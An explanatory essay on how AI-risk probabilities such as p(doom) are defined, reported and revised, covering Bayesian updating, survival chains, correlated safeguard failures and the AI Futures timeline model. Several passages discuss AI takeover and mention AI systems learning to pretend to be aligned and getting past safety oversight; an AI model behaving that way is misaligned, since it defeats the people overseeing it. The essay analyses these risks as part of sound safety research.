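# How changing AI timelines and political conditions revise estimates of a safe outcome

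## What is being estimated

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches and then exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work. A superintelligence would be a system far better than the best humans at all of this work. AI safety researchers worry about two broad dangers. People might use powerful AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon, or people might lose control of AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to.

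Many researchers, along with company heads and journalists, state the chance of disaster from AI as a percentage. They revise it as AI improves faster or slower than they expected, as governments gain or lose interest, and as investors put money in or pull back. To judge whether a change from 20% to 30% makes sense, a reader has to know which outcome the 20% referred to. People who quote the figures often disagree about this without noticing.

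### Which outcomes count

An outcome is safe if people either build advanced AI or deliberately hold it back, and humanity survives without permanently losing control. This is a low standard. A world with mass unemployment would meet it, and so would a world in which a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else forever, because the rulers would still be human.

The better-known estimate is p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The notation began as shorthand on internet forums, apparently in 2009, and reached the newspapers in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, as the Axios reporter Herb Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The chance of a safe outcome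 is roughly 100% minus p(doom), but not exactly, because many people count a permanent human dictatorship as doom even though no machine has taken control.

Doom differs from an ordinary disaster in being permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. It calls a risk existential when humanity could never recover its full potential, and includes three quite different outcomes: AI systems permanently disempower humanity, a totalitarian regime takes hold that nobody can remove, or everyone dies. A cyberattack that wrecked a country's banks would be terrible, but it would not count towards p(doom) because humanity could recover.

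AI takeover is a narrower event in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, whether or not people die. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a separate estimate for each of these events.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
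| AI takeover of either kind | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years | 46% |

The last figure is so much larger because it includes wars, permanent dictatorships and other failures during a period of very fast change, which Christiano would not necessarily describe as caused by AI. A news outlet could report almost any row of the table as "Christiano's p(doom)", and two headlines on May 3, 2023 gave different figures. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) referred to a takeover with many or most humans dead, while another outlet's headline put the chance of "doom" at 50%. Each figure was close to one of Christiano's estimates, but a reader who saw the headlines a month apart would have wrongly concluded that he had changed his mind.

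People disagree about how often an AI takeover would also mean mass death. Some supporters of an international halt to superintelligence argue that AI systems that had disempowered humanity would plausibly go on to destroy it, either to stop people from building rival systems or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Christiano guessed that most humans die in about half of takeovers, largely because he finds it plausible that AI systems would care about people at least a little. People who hold the first view can therefore use nearly the same probability for takeover and extinction, while Christiano's probability of takeover is about twice his probability of a takeover that kills most people.

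### By what date, and on what condition

A probability also needs a time limit. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20%. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the period as the next three decades. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said more than 10% within one decade. Hubinger's figure is the more alarming because it covers a shorter period. A steady 10% risk per decade would compound to about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³), though the risk may not be steady.

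In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. A commenter who thought this overconfident offered 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. Their estimates of extinction by 2050 were nearly the same, but their estimates of doom differed fivefold. Extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's p(doom) and about a sixth of the commenter's.

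Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026 for the case where someone creates superintelligence. A forecast without that condition includes the chance that nobody does, whether because the science stalls or because governments forbid it, so it will normally be lower. A condition can also concern what people do. Christiano's 15% for takeover by systems that humans build takes into account efforts to prevent it. He guessed about 50% if there were no such effort, but warned that "no effort" is a vague scenario.

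Two people can therefore agree completely about the world and still report different numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben both see an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, including a 40% chance that it happens in the next ten years. Both think there is a 25% chance that AI would then promptly take over, whatever the date, and that half of all takeovers would quickly kill everyone. A reporter asks each of them for a p(doom). Ana takes the question to mean extinction within ten years and answers 5% (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5). Ben takes it to mean takeover if someone builds superintelligence and answers 25%. The reporter's article will present them as an optimist and a pessimist, even though they agree on every probability.

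One person can hold two estimates at once. In 2024, Hinton put the danger above 50% based on his own reasoning, and at 10–20% after accounting for other people's opinions.

### Terms that recur in the forecasts

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. Someone waiting for a parcel might have a similar distribution, with a 10% chance that it comes today, a 50% chance that it comes by Thursday and near certainty by the end of next week. If the courier's website then shows the parcel on a van, the whole distribution moves earlier. Forecasters mean this kind of shift when they say their timelines have become shorter, and they may still give substantial probability to dates decades away.

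Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Its length matters because it affects how much time people have to respond to the risks. According to Grey and Segerie, the world might go through a long period of catastrophic but survivable risks, or an existential risk might emerge suddenly, depending on the takeoff.

Political will is how much governments and companies will give up to reduce the risk from AI. It is defined by sacrifice because almost everyone favors safety when it requires none. For example, after a car hits a child outside a school, parents all over town will sign a petition. The town's political will is measured by whether, five years later, drivers accept a lower speed limit and taxpayers fund a crossing guard.

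Conditional risk is the probability of disaster given a stated arrival date or political situation. An overall estimate of AI risk can change even if every conditional risk stays the same, because some situations come to seem more or less likely. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) distinguished five levels of effort and put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under the strongest, Plan A, and at 75% under Plan E, which involves almost no effort. Greenblatt could keep both numbers and still revise the overall estimate after coming to think Plan A less likely.

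### The spread of published figures

Published values of p(doom) cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has given 0%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said less than 0.01%, and Scribner quotes his more recent view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." The statistician Nate Silver gave 5–10% and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio 20%. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts it above 95%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, once answered 10–90%. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no.

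These estimates are judgments, not measured frequencies. One can check a weather forecaster's "10% chance of rain" by counting how often it rained on days with that forecast, but there are no past superintelligences to count. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess." Christiano asked readers to treat the 2023 percentages as having half a significant figure, and admitted that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next without any new evidence.

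If a careful forecaster's estimate can vary by fifteen points on its own, a ten-point revision may mean nothing. But the gap between LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 95% is too large for clearer terms to close, because they disagree about how the world works.

There is also an argument that the exact value hardly matters. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Yudkowsky's book, argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field. It also questions whether people's p(doom) numbers are close to reality and criticizes insiders for swapping them at parties like science fiction. The argument works for deciding whether to be alarmed, but it is less useful for choosing between two policies, which requires knowing how much each one lowers the risk.

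### The 10% figure in public

Until recently, mostly specialists discussed this. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade." Hubinger publicly agreed and put the probability at more than 10%. By September 10, the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

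Coxon's period ends around 2030 and Hubinger's around 2036, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) merged the two periods in its opening line, which said the researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade." A second Axios article, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, set Hinton's 10–20% for extinction beside a 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a different event. Amodei was estimating the chance of things going "really, really badly," which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

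Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for calculated fear marketing by a company weeks away from going public. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found the responses from inside the company more shocking than the resignation. GDN Online noted that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how a future system would wipe people out.

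Axios also asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about the stakes but less so about the evidence, because aviation engineers have records of past flights, whereas Hubinger's 10% reflects one person's uncertainty about a machine that does not exist yet.

Pollsters went into the field within days, and their results need the same care as the experts' numbers.

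- The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- Before the controversy, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 27% had called extinction from AI likely, as Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

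The difference between 27% and 73% does not show a rise, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide to change because it compares concern in 2023 with concern now. The share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. The public's main fear also differs from Hubinger's. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

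When an expert changes a risk estimate, lawmakers, investors and voters now hear about it, and their reaction can change the risk itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called a briefing for senators the week after Coxon's post. Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed the work. If such opinions become law, a forecaster who raised a risk estimate in September may have reason to lower it again. But they may not. In the poll that Jain reported, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI off that list.

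## The arithmetic of a revision

An overall estimate of a safe outcome is a weighted average. A forecaster imagines the different situations in which powerful AI might arrive, judges the chance of safety in each one, and counts the likelier situations more heavily. If the situations differ by arrival date and by politics, the sum is

S = Σ P(t,g) × s(t,g)

Here t is the arrival date and g is the political situation, meaning how hard governments and companies are trying to reduce the risk. P(t,g) is the probability of that combination, s(t,g) is the chance of a safe outcome given both, and Σ means adding up P times s for every combination. Greenblatt's figures for Plans A and E are risks of takeover given each plan, so they bear on s, while the probability of each plan belongs in P.

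### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Clara sorts the future into four situations, according to whether AI arrives early or late and whether the political response is strong or weak. She starts with a 30% chance that AI arrives early. If it does, she gives a strong political response only a 10% chance, because laws and treaties take years. If AI arrives late, she gives a strong response a 40% chance. The chance of both early arrival and a strong response is therefore 3% (0.3 × 0.1).

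| Situation | Chance of safety | Weight at first | Weight after faster AI progress | Weight after political news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, weak politics | 55% | 27% | 54% | 42% |
| Early, strong politics | 80% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Late, weak politics | 70% | 42% | 24% | 20% |
| Late, strong politics | 90% | 28% | 16% | 20% |
| **Overall chance of safety** | | **71.9%** | **65.7%** | **69.5%** |

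After a run of impressive AI releases, Clara doubles her probability of early arrival from 30% to 60%, and her overall estimate of a safe outcome falls from 71.9% to 65.7%. A year later, several governments open serious negotiations. She raises her probability of strong politics to 30% if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late, which brings her overall estimate up to 69.5%. She doesn't change her probability of safety in any of the four situations.

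Estimating dates and politics separately and then multiplying understates the revision, because early arrival leaves governments less time to act. When Clara doubles the chance of early arrival, her overall chance of strong politics drops from 31% to 22% before she has heard any political news, and her estimate of a safe outcome falls by about 6 points. If she had used 31% for early and late arrival alike, her first estimate would have been 72.2%, which is almost right, but the doubling would have lowered it only to 68.1%, a fall of about 4 points.

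A strong enough political response could also delay AI, or a sudden leap in AI could frighten governments into acting. If this fear were the main effect, treating arrival dates and politics as independent would make early arrival look worse than it is.

### Splitting a revision in two

Any revision divides exactly into a part from changed weights and a part from changed conditional chances:

S_new − S_old = Σ(P_new − P_old) × s_old + ΣP_new × (s_new − s_old)

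Both of Clara's revisions so far belong entirely to the first sum. Suppose a safety technique she was counting on then fails in testing, and she lowers the chance of safety under early arrival and weak politics from 55% to 50%. That situation has a weight of 42%, so her overall estimate falls by another 2.1 points, to 67.4%. The total drop is now about 4.5 points, with 2.4 from changes in the weights and 2.1 from the change in a conditional chance.

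Economists use the same split to explain why two populations have different averages. They call it the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, and *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives it in this form. For instance, part of a pay gap between two groups may arise because they hold different jobs, and the rest because they are paid differently for the same job.

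*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes a problem with this method. When both parts change, they have a joint effect, and the formula has to assign it to one part or the other. If Clara had applied the failed test to her original weights, when early arrival with weak politics counted for 27%, it would have lowered her estimate by only about 1.4 points, and the weights would have accounted for the other 3.1. Changed weights therefore explain either about half of her revision or about 70% of it, depending on which change is applied first, and that choice is arbitrary. Whether a forecaster is right to say that a revision was "mostly timelines" may depend on the same choice.

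### The effect of a deadline

Many published estimates of doom are for a specific date, which makes them very sensitive to timelines. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2035, and a 15% chance that it promptly causes a disaster if it does. The estimate of doom by 2035 is then 6%. If faster progress raises the chance of arrival by 2035 to 80%, the estimate doubles to 12%, even though the chance that AI causes a disaster once it arrives is still 15%.

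Now suppose the same forecaster has always put the probability that AI eventually arrives at 90%, and that the 15% chance of doom if it arrives doesn't depend on the date. The probability of doom at any time is then 13.5% both before and after the revision. An interviewer could truthfully report that the forecaster's estimate had doubled or that it had not changed, depending on whether the question included a deadline.

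### How evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 20% is 1 to 4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose Clara gives a 20% chance that two rival governments will sign an enforceable AI treaty within five years. This summer they will decide whether to let each other's inspectors into a data center. She thinks they are 60% likely to do so if a treaty is coming and 20% likely if it is not, so admitting inspectors has a likelihood ratio of 3. It would raise her odds of a treaty from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. A refusal is 40% likely if a treaty is coming and 80% likely if it is not, so it would halve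 her odds to 1:8, a probability of 11%.

Before the summer, Clara can also work out how likely each answer is. The governments have a 28% chance of agreeing (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) and a 72% chance of refusing. The average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by these chances, is 20%, the same as her current estimate. Under Bayes' rule, today's estimate must always equal the weighted average of tomorrow's possible estimates, which is called conservation of expected evidence. If the average came out at 25%, Clara would already have a reason to raise her estimate to 25%.

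The rule applies to probabilities, but not always to other ways of expressing them, such as odds. Clara's present odds are 0.25, while the average of her future odds is 0.30. A commenter on *Is Metaculus slow to update*, a post about the forecasting site Metaculus, derived a similar result for the logarithm of the odds, a scale that some forecasters prefer for very small and very large probabilities.

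### Carlsmith on predictable updating

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AI in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that when a company releases a better model, many people who had not been worried about AI try it and become worried. This is reasonable if the progress surprised them, but people who expected it should have been worried already.

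The rule allows a forecaster to know which way an estimate will probably move, though many people think it doesn't. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, will be "scary smart," and puts doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. The overall estimate is 42%. This person should expect an 80% chance of the estimate rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of it falling by 32, so the average change is zero even though they will probably become more worried.

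Carlsmith takes another example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You will pass a sign one mile ahead only if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, which means there is a waterfall and your chance of dying rises to 10%. You will then probably go over a small waterfall and live. On some moderate views of AI, powerful systems are expected by 2070 and pose a small risk once they arrive. People who hold such a view should expect to grow more worried as powerful AI approaches and to be relieved afterwards.

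But the rule limits how much more worried the passenger should be, and in the boat the increase is two points. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% has either learned something else about the river or never believed the 8%. More generally, Carlsmith points out that people should give at most a 1-in-x chance to their own estimate rising x-fold, which means at most 50% for a doubling and 10% for a tenfold rise. If someone at 1% had a one-in-five chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 2 points to the average of their possible future estimates, more than the 1% they started with.

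This makes extreme estimates harder to defend. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at about one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1-in-10,000 chance that evidence will ever raise it to 0.2%. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who puts the risk at 99.99% should be at least 99% sure that their estimate will never drop to 99%.

Carlsmith thinks he probably broke the rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently capable AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the systems exist. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than 8% would suggest when actually facing such systems, and he soon more than doubled the 5% estimate. By his 2021 numbers, a doubling should have been less than 50% likely. He considers whether new evidence justified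 the change, but leans towards a simpler explanation, that the old number was wrong. In that case, the revision could break the rule and still improve the estimate. He advises admitting such mistakes rather than holding an estimate down to stay consistent.

One weakness in the essay is how much Carlsmith trusts his later, more frightened self. He raises the objection that someone afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once on board, and should not adjust their estimate for this in advance. He calls it a judgment call and generally sides with his future self, who will have seen more. That is sensible when the future self has new information about AI, but less so when the danger has only become more vivid.

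### Testing a forecaster from the numbers alone

An outsider usually sees a forecaster's successive estimates but not the evidence behind them. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test of rational updating that uses only the estimates. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They proved that for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who keep revising their estimates should, on average, be growing more certain.

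They illustrate this with the probability that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

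When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The same people tended to move too much in both halves of the year, which suggests a personal habit and not just noise. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may help explain this, because it reports experiments in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI news daily gets a great deal of weak evidence, and so may revise their estimates too much.

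The test is much less useful for judging one person whose estimate only rises. Suppose a forecaster's p(doom) goes from 10% to 30% in ten steps of two points. The total movement is 0.004. Augenblick and Rabin would need movement above 1.64 to reject, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that a single forecaster starting at 10% follows Bayes' rule. Even large swings seldom add up to enough. Christiano admitted that he might say 50% one day and 33% the next. Starting from 50%, it would take about 75 such changes to pass the lowest threshold Augenblick and Rabin could prove, even though swings like these seem clearly excessive.

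A steady rise in an estimate is not suspicious in itself either. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Each day without a gaffe, a sensible observer slightly raises their estimate of his chances. If he never makes one, the estimate climbs steadily to 100%. A forecaster who thinks AI will be disastrous unless progress stalls will likewise raise their estimate of disaster each year that progress does not stall. With a fixed deadline, an estimate can instead fall steadily. Someone who sees a 1% chance of disaster each year until 2050 will lower their estimate for "doom by 2050" every year that passes without one.

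The movement test is also poorly suited to detecting the mistake Carlsmith suspects he made, which is starting from the wrong estimate. It detects people whose estimates drift back towards 50% too often, and Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one particular answer. In one simulation, people updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 sequences of estimates, the movement test detected the mistake only 6% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm. Checking whether the average change was zero detected it 52% of the time.

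For a single rising number, his 1-in-x limit is the better test. A perfectly sensible forecaster has up to a one-in-three chance of going from 10% to 30%, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from that rise. The chance of going from 1% to 30% is at most one in thirty, which is suspicious, but only if the outsider picked the forecaster beforehand, and journalists tend to pick people because they have changed their minds. Forecasters also read the same news, so a hundred of them raising their estimates together may be one unlikely event rather than a hundred.

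A large collection of revisions could be checked more broadly for whether the starting belief predicts the change that follows, which *Martingale Score* (2025) measures for reasoning in AI language models. It should not for someone who follows Bayes' rule. If people who start high reliably go higher, and people who start low go lower, they are becoming more entrenched instead of learning. The simplest check on one forecaster is to ask in advance what the estimate will be if GPT-7, for example, is much better than expected, and what it will be if GPT-7 is disappointing. The two answers, weighted by how likely each outcome is, have to average out to today's estimate, and one of them can be compared with what the forecaster says later.

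### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build up the probability of doom differently. They list four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals prevent it from destroying us.
- It arrives with dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable such systems.

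Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four coins, where a single head saves humanity. They calculate the result for several imaginary people.

| Person | Barriers | Ban | Goals | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
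| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a given way of surviving works if the earlier ones have failed. Doom here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover AI systems merely holding political power, so it is narrower than failing to reach a safe outcome as defined earlier. Its horizon is a few thousand years, so a ban that lasted fifty years would not count as a success.

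Cappelen and colleagues stress how quickly modest disagreements compound, but they overstate the result when they write that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34%, a difference of about threefold. The 6,561 figure is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction.

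Their main argument is that low estimates of doom require a lot of confidence in some way of surviving. To keep doom at or below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that barriers or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI must still be at least 75% sure that its goals or oversight of it would save us if it were built. This moves the burden of proof to the skeptic, who has to say which way of surviving will work and why, instead of just finding a weak step in a story about how AI destroys humanity.

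The chain also makes some revisions very simple. If the believer in alignment raises the estimated chance of a ban from 20% to 40%, the chance that the ban fails drops from 80% to 60%. The chance of doom falls by the same proportion, a quarter, from 21.6% to 16.2%, provided the later chances stay the same. Arrival dates are harder to handle because they do not appear in the chain. A forecaster whose timelines shorten has to work out separately how this affects a ban, alignment and oversight. The weighted sum is more convenient for that purpose.

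### When the failures are correlated

The multiplication is correct as long as each probability is estimated assuming the earlier failures have happened. It is easy to estimate each one separately instead, and multiplying those estimates can make doom look far too unlikely.

Suppose each of the four ways of surviving has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of doom, meaning that all four fail, is 6.25%. Now suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, and failures are independent within each kind. In the hard kind, AI is difficult to control and governments are careless, and each way of surviving fails 80% of the time. In the easy kind, each fails 20% of the time. Each still fails 50% of the time overall, but the chance of doom is now 20.6%, more than three times as high. Nearly all of that risk comes from the hard worlds, where all four are much more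 likely to fail together.

The chain gives the same answer if the forecaster conditions each probability on the earlier failures. The failure of the first way of surviving is evidence of being in a hard world, so the chance that the second fails rises to 68%. The chance of failure is 76% for the third and 79% for the fourth, and the product of all four chances is 20.6%. The moderate optimist's four 50% chances are therefore more optimistic than they look, because they include a 50% chance that the fourth way succeeds even after the other three have failed.

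Extra safeguards add no protection if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

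To see where real methods fall between these extremes, Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning AI with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest methods, including the standard one of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if AI systems learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. Two methods had fewer weaknesses but were much more expensive, so companies in a race would be reluctant to use them. Dung and Mai based these judgments on reasoning rather than experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory. It also covers only alignment methods, one of the four ways to survive. But one of the seven conditions, unwillingness to pay for safety, would plainly also weaken a ban and oversight.

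Correlation can also help humanity, if the failure of one protection makes another more likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents are one of the most likely routes to a ban on AI. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, there is no ban, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. In that world, a forecaster who heard in 2030 that oversight was working should raise the probability that oversight succeeds and lower the probability of a ban.

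## How forecasts of AI's arrival are made and why they move

Most people's timelines are hard to examine because they consist of a date and some intuition. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, instead publishes a mathematical model and its assumptions, and revises its forecasts several times a year. The group became widely known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group explains each revision, so outsiders can see how much of the change came from news about AI and how much from rethinking the model.

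### From computing power to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes one leading AI company that uses computing power, human researchers and its own AI systems to improve its software. The model combines hardware and software into effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm lets the company train an equally good system with half the computing power, effective compute doubles, just as it would if the company used twice as many chips.

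More effective compute produces more capable AI, which does more of the research, which improves the software faster. Two things hold this loop back. Each improvement takes more research to find than the last, and researchers need computing power to run experiments, however fast they can write the code. The loop passes four main milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
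- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The company no longer needs human researchers.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.
- **Superintelligence:** AI beats the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional.

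The speed of takeoff depends mostly on whether AI systems' research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the model behind AI 2027, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the December 2025 model, if only research taste was improving, each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months in the first case and 13 years in the second. Growth in computing power makes the forecasts less extreme than this, and doublings still got faster in 38% of the December simulations.

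The forecasters run many simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range of plausible values. Only some of these ranges are based on data, and the others are guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the result. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

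### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it would take. At first they estimated this from one trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that they added two more trends in August 2026.

The original trend comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the AI completes half the time. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

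Nobody knows what that horizon is. A reader of the AI Futures Project pointed out that in late 2025 Kokotajlo put it at 3 years and Lifland at 125. If horizons double every five and a half months, as both men assumed at the time, Lifland's higher estimate adds about two and a half years to the wait.

People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. The project's forecasters argue that they eventually must, because an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A physicist who commented on the model replied that a programmer does perhaps ten years' worth of coding in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Its horizon could keep growing at the ordinary rate without ever becoming infinite, just as chess programs kept improving after they passed the human champions. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential in the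 December model, his date for the Automated Coder became five years later, 2034.

METR's measurements also have flaws. The people who set the human times tended to be more skilled on longer tasks, and an AI that improves at some tasks can get a lower score because of how METR fits its curve. Longer tasks are also much more expensive to build, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have practically given up measuring horizons by 2027.

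He preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extend is uplift minus 1. If it doubles at a steady rate, the wait for the Automated Coder is

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x at the milestone. With these numbers, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers.

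| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | Late 2027 |
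| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | Early 2030 |

The starting value of 4x is the average answer from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.2x is the top of the range found in a METR study, 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Measured as uplift minus 1, the staff's average is 15 times the top of METR's range, yet the arrival dates are only 20 months apart. Halving the starting value adds only one doubling time to the wait, whereas doubling the doubling time doubles the whole wait.

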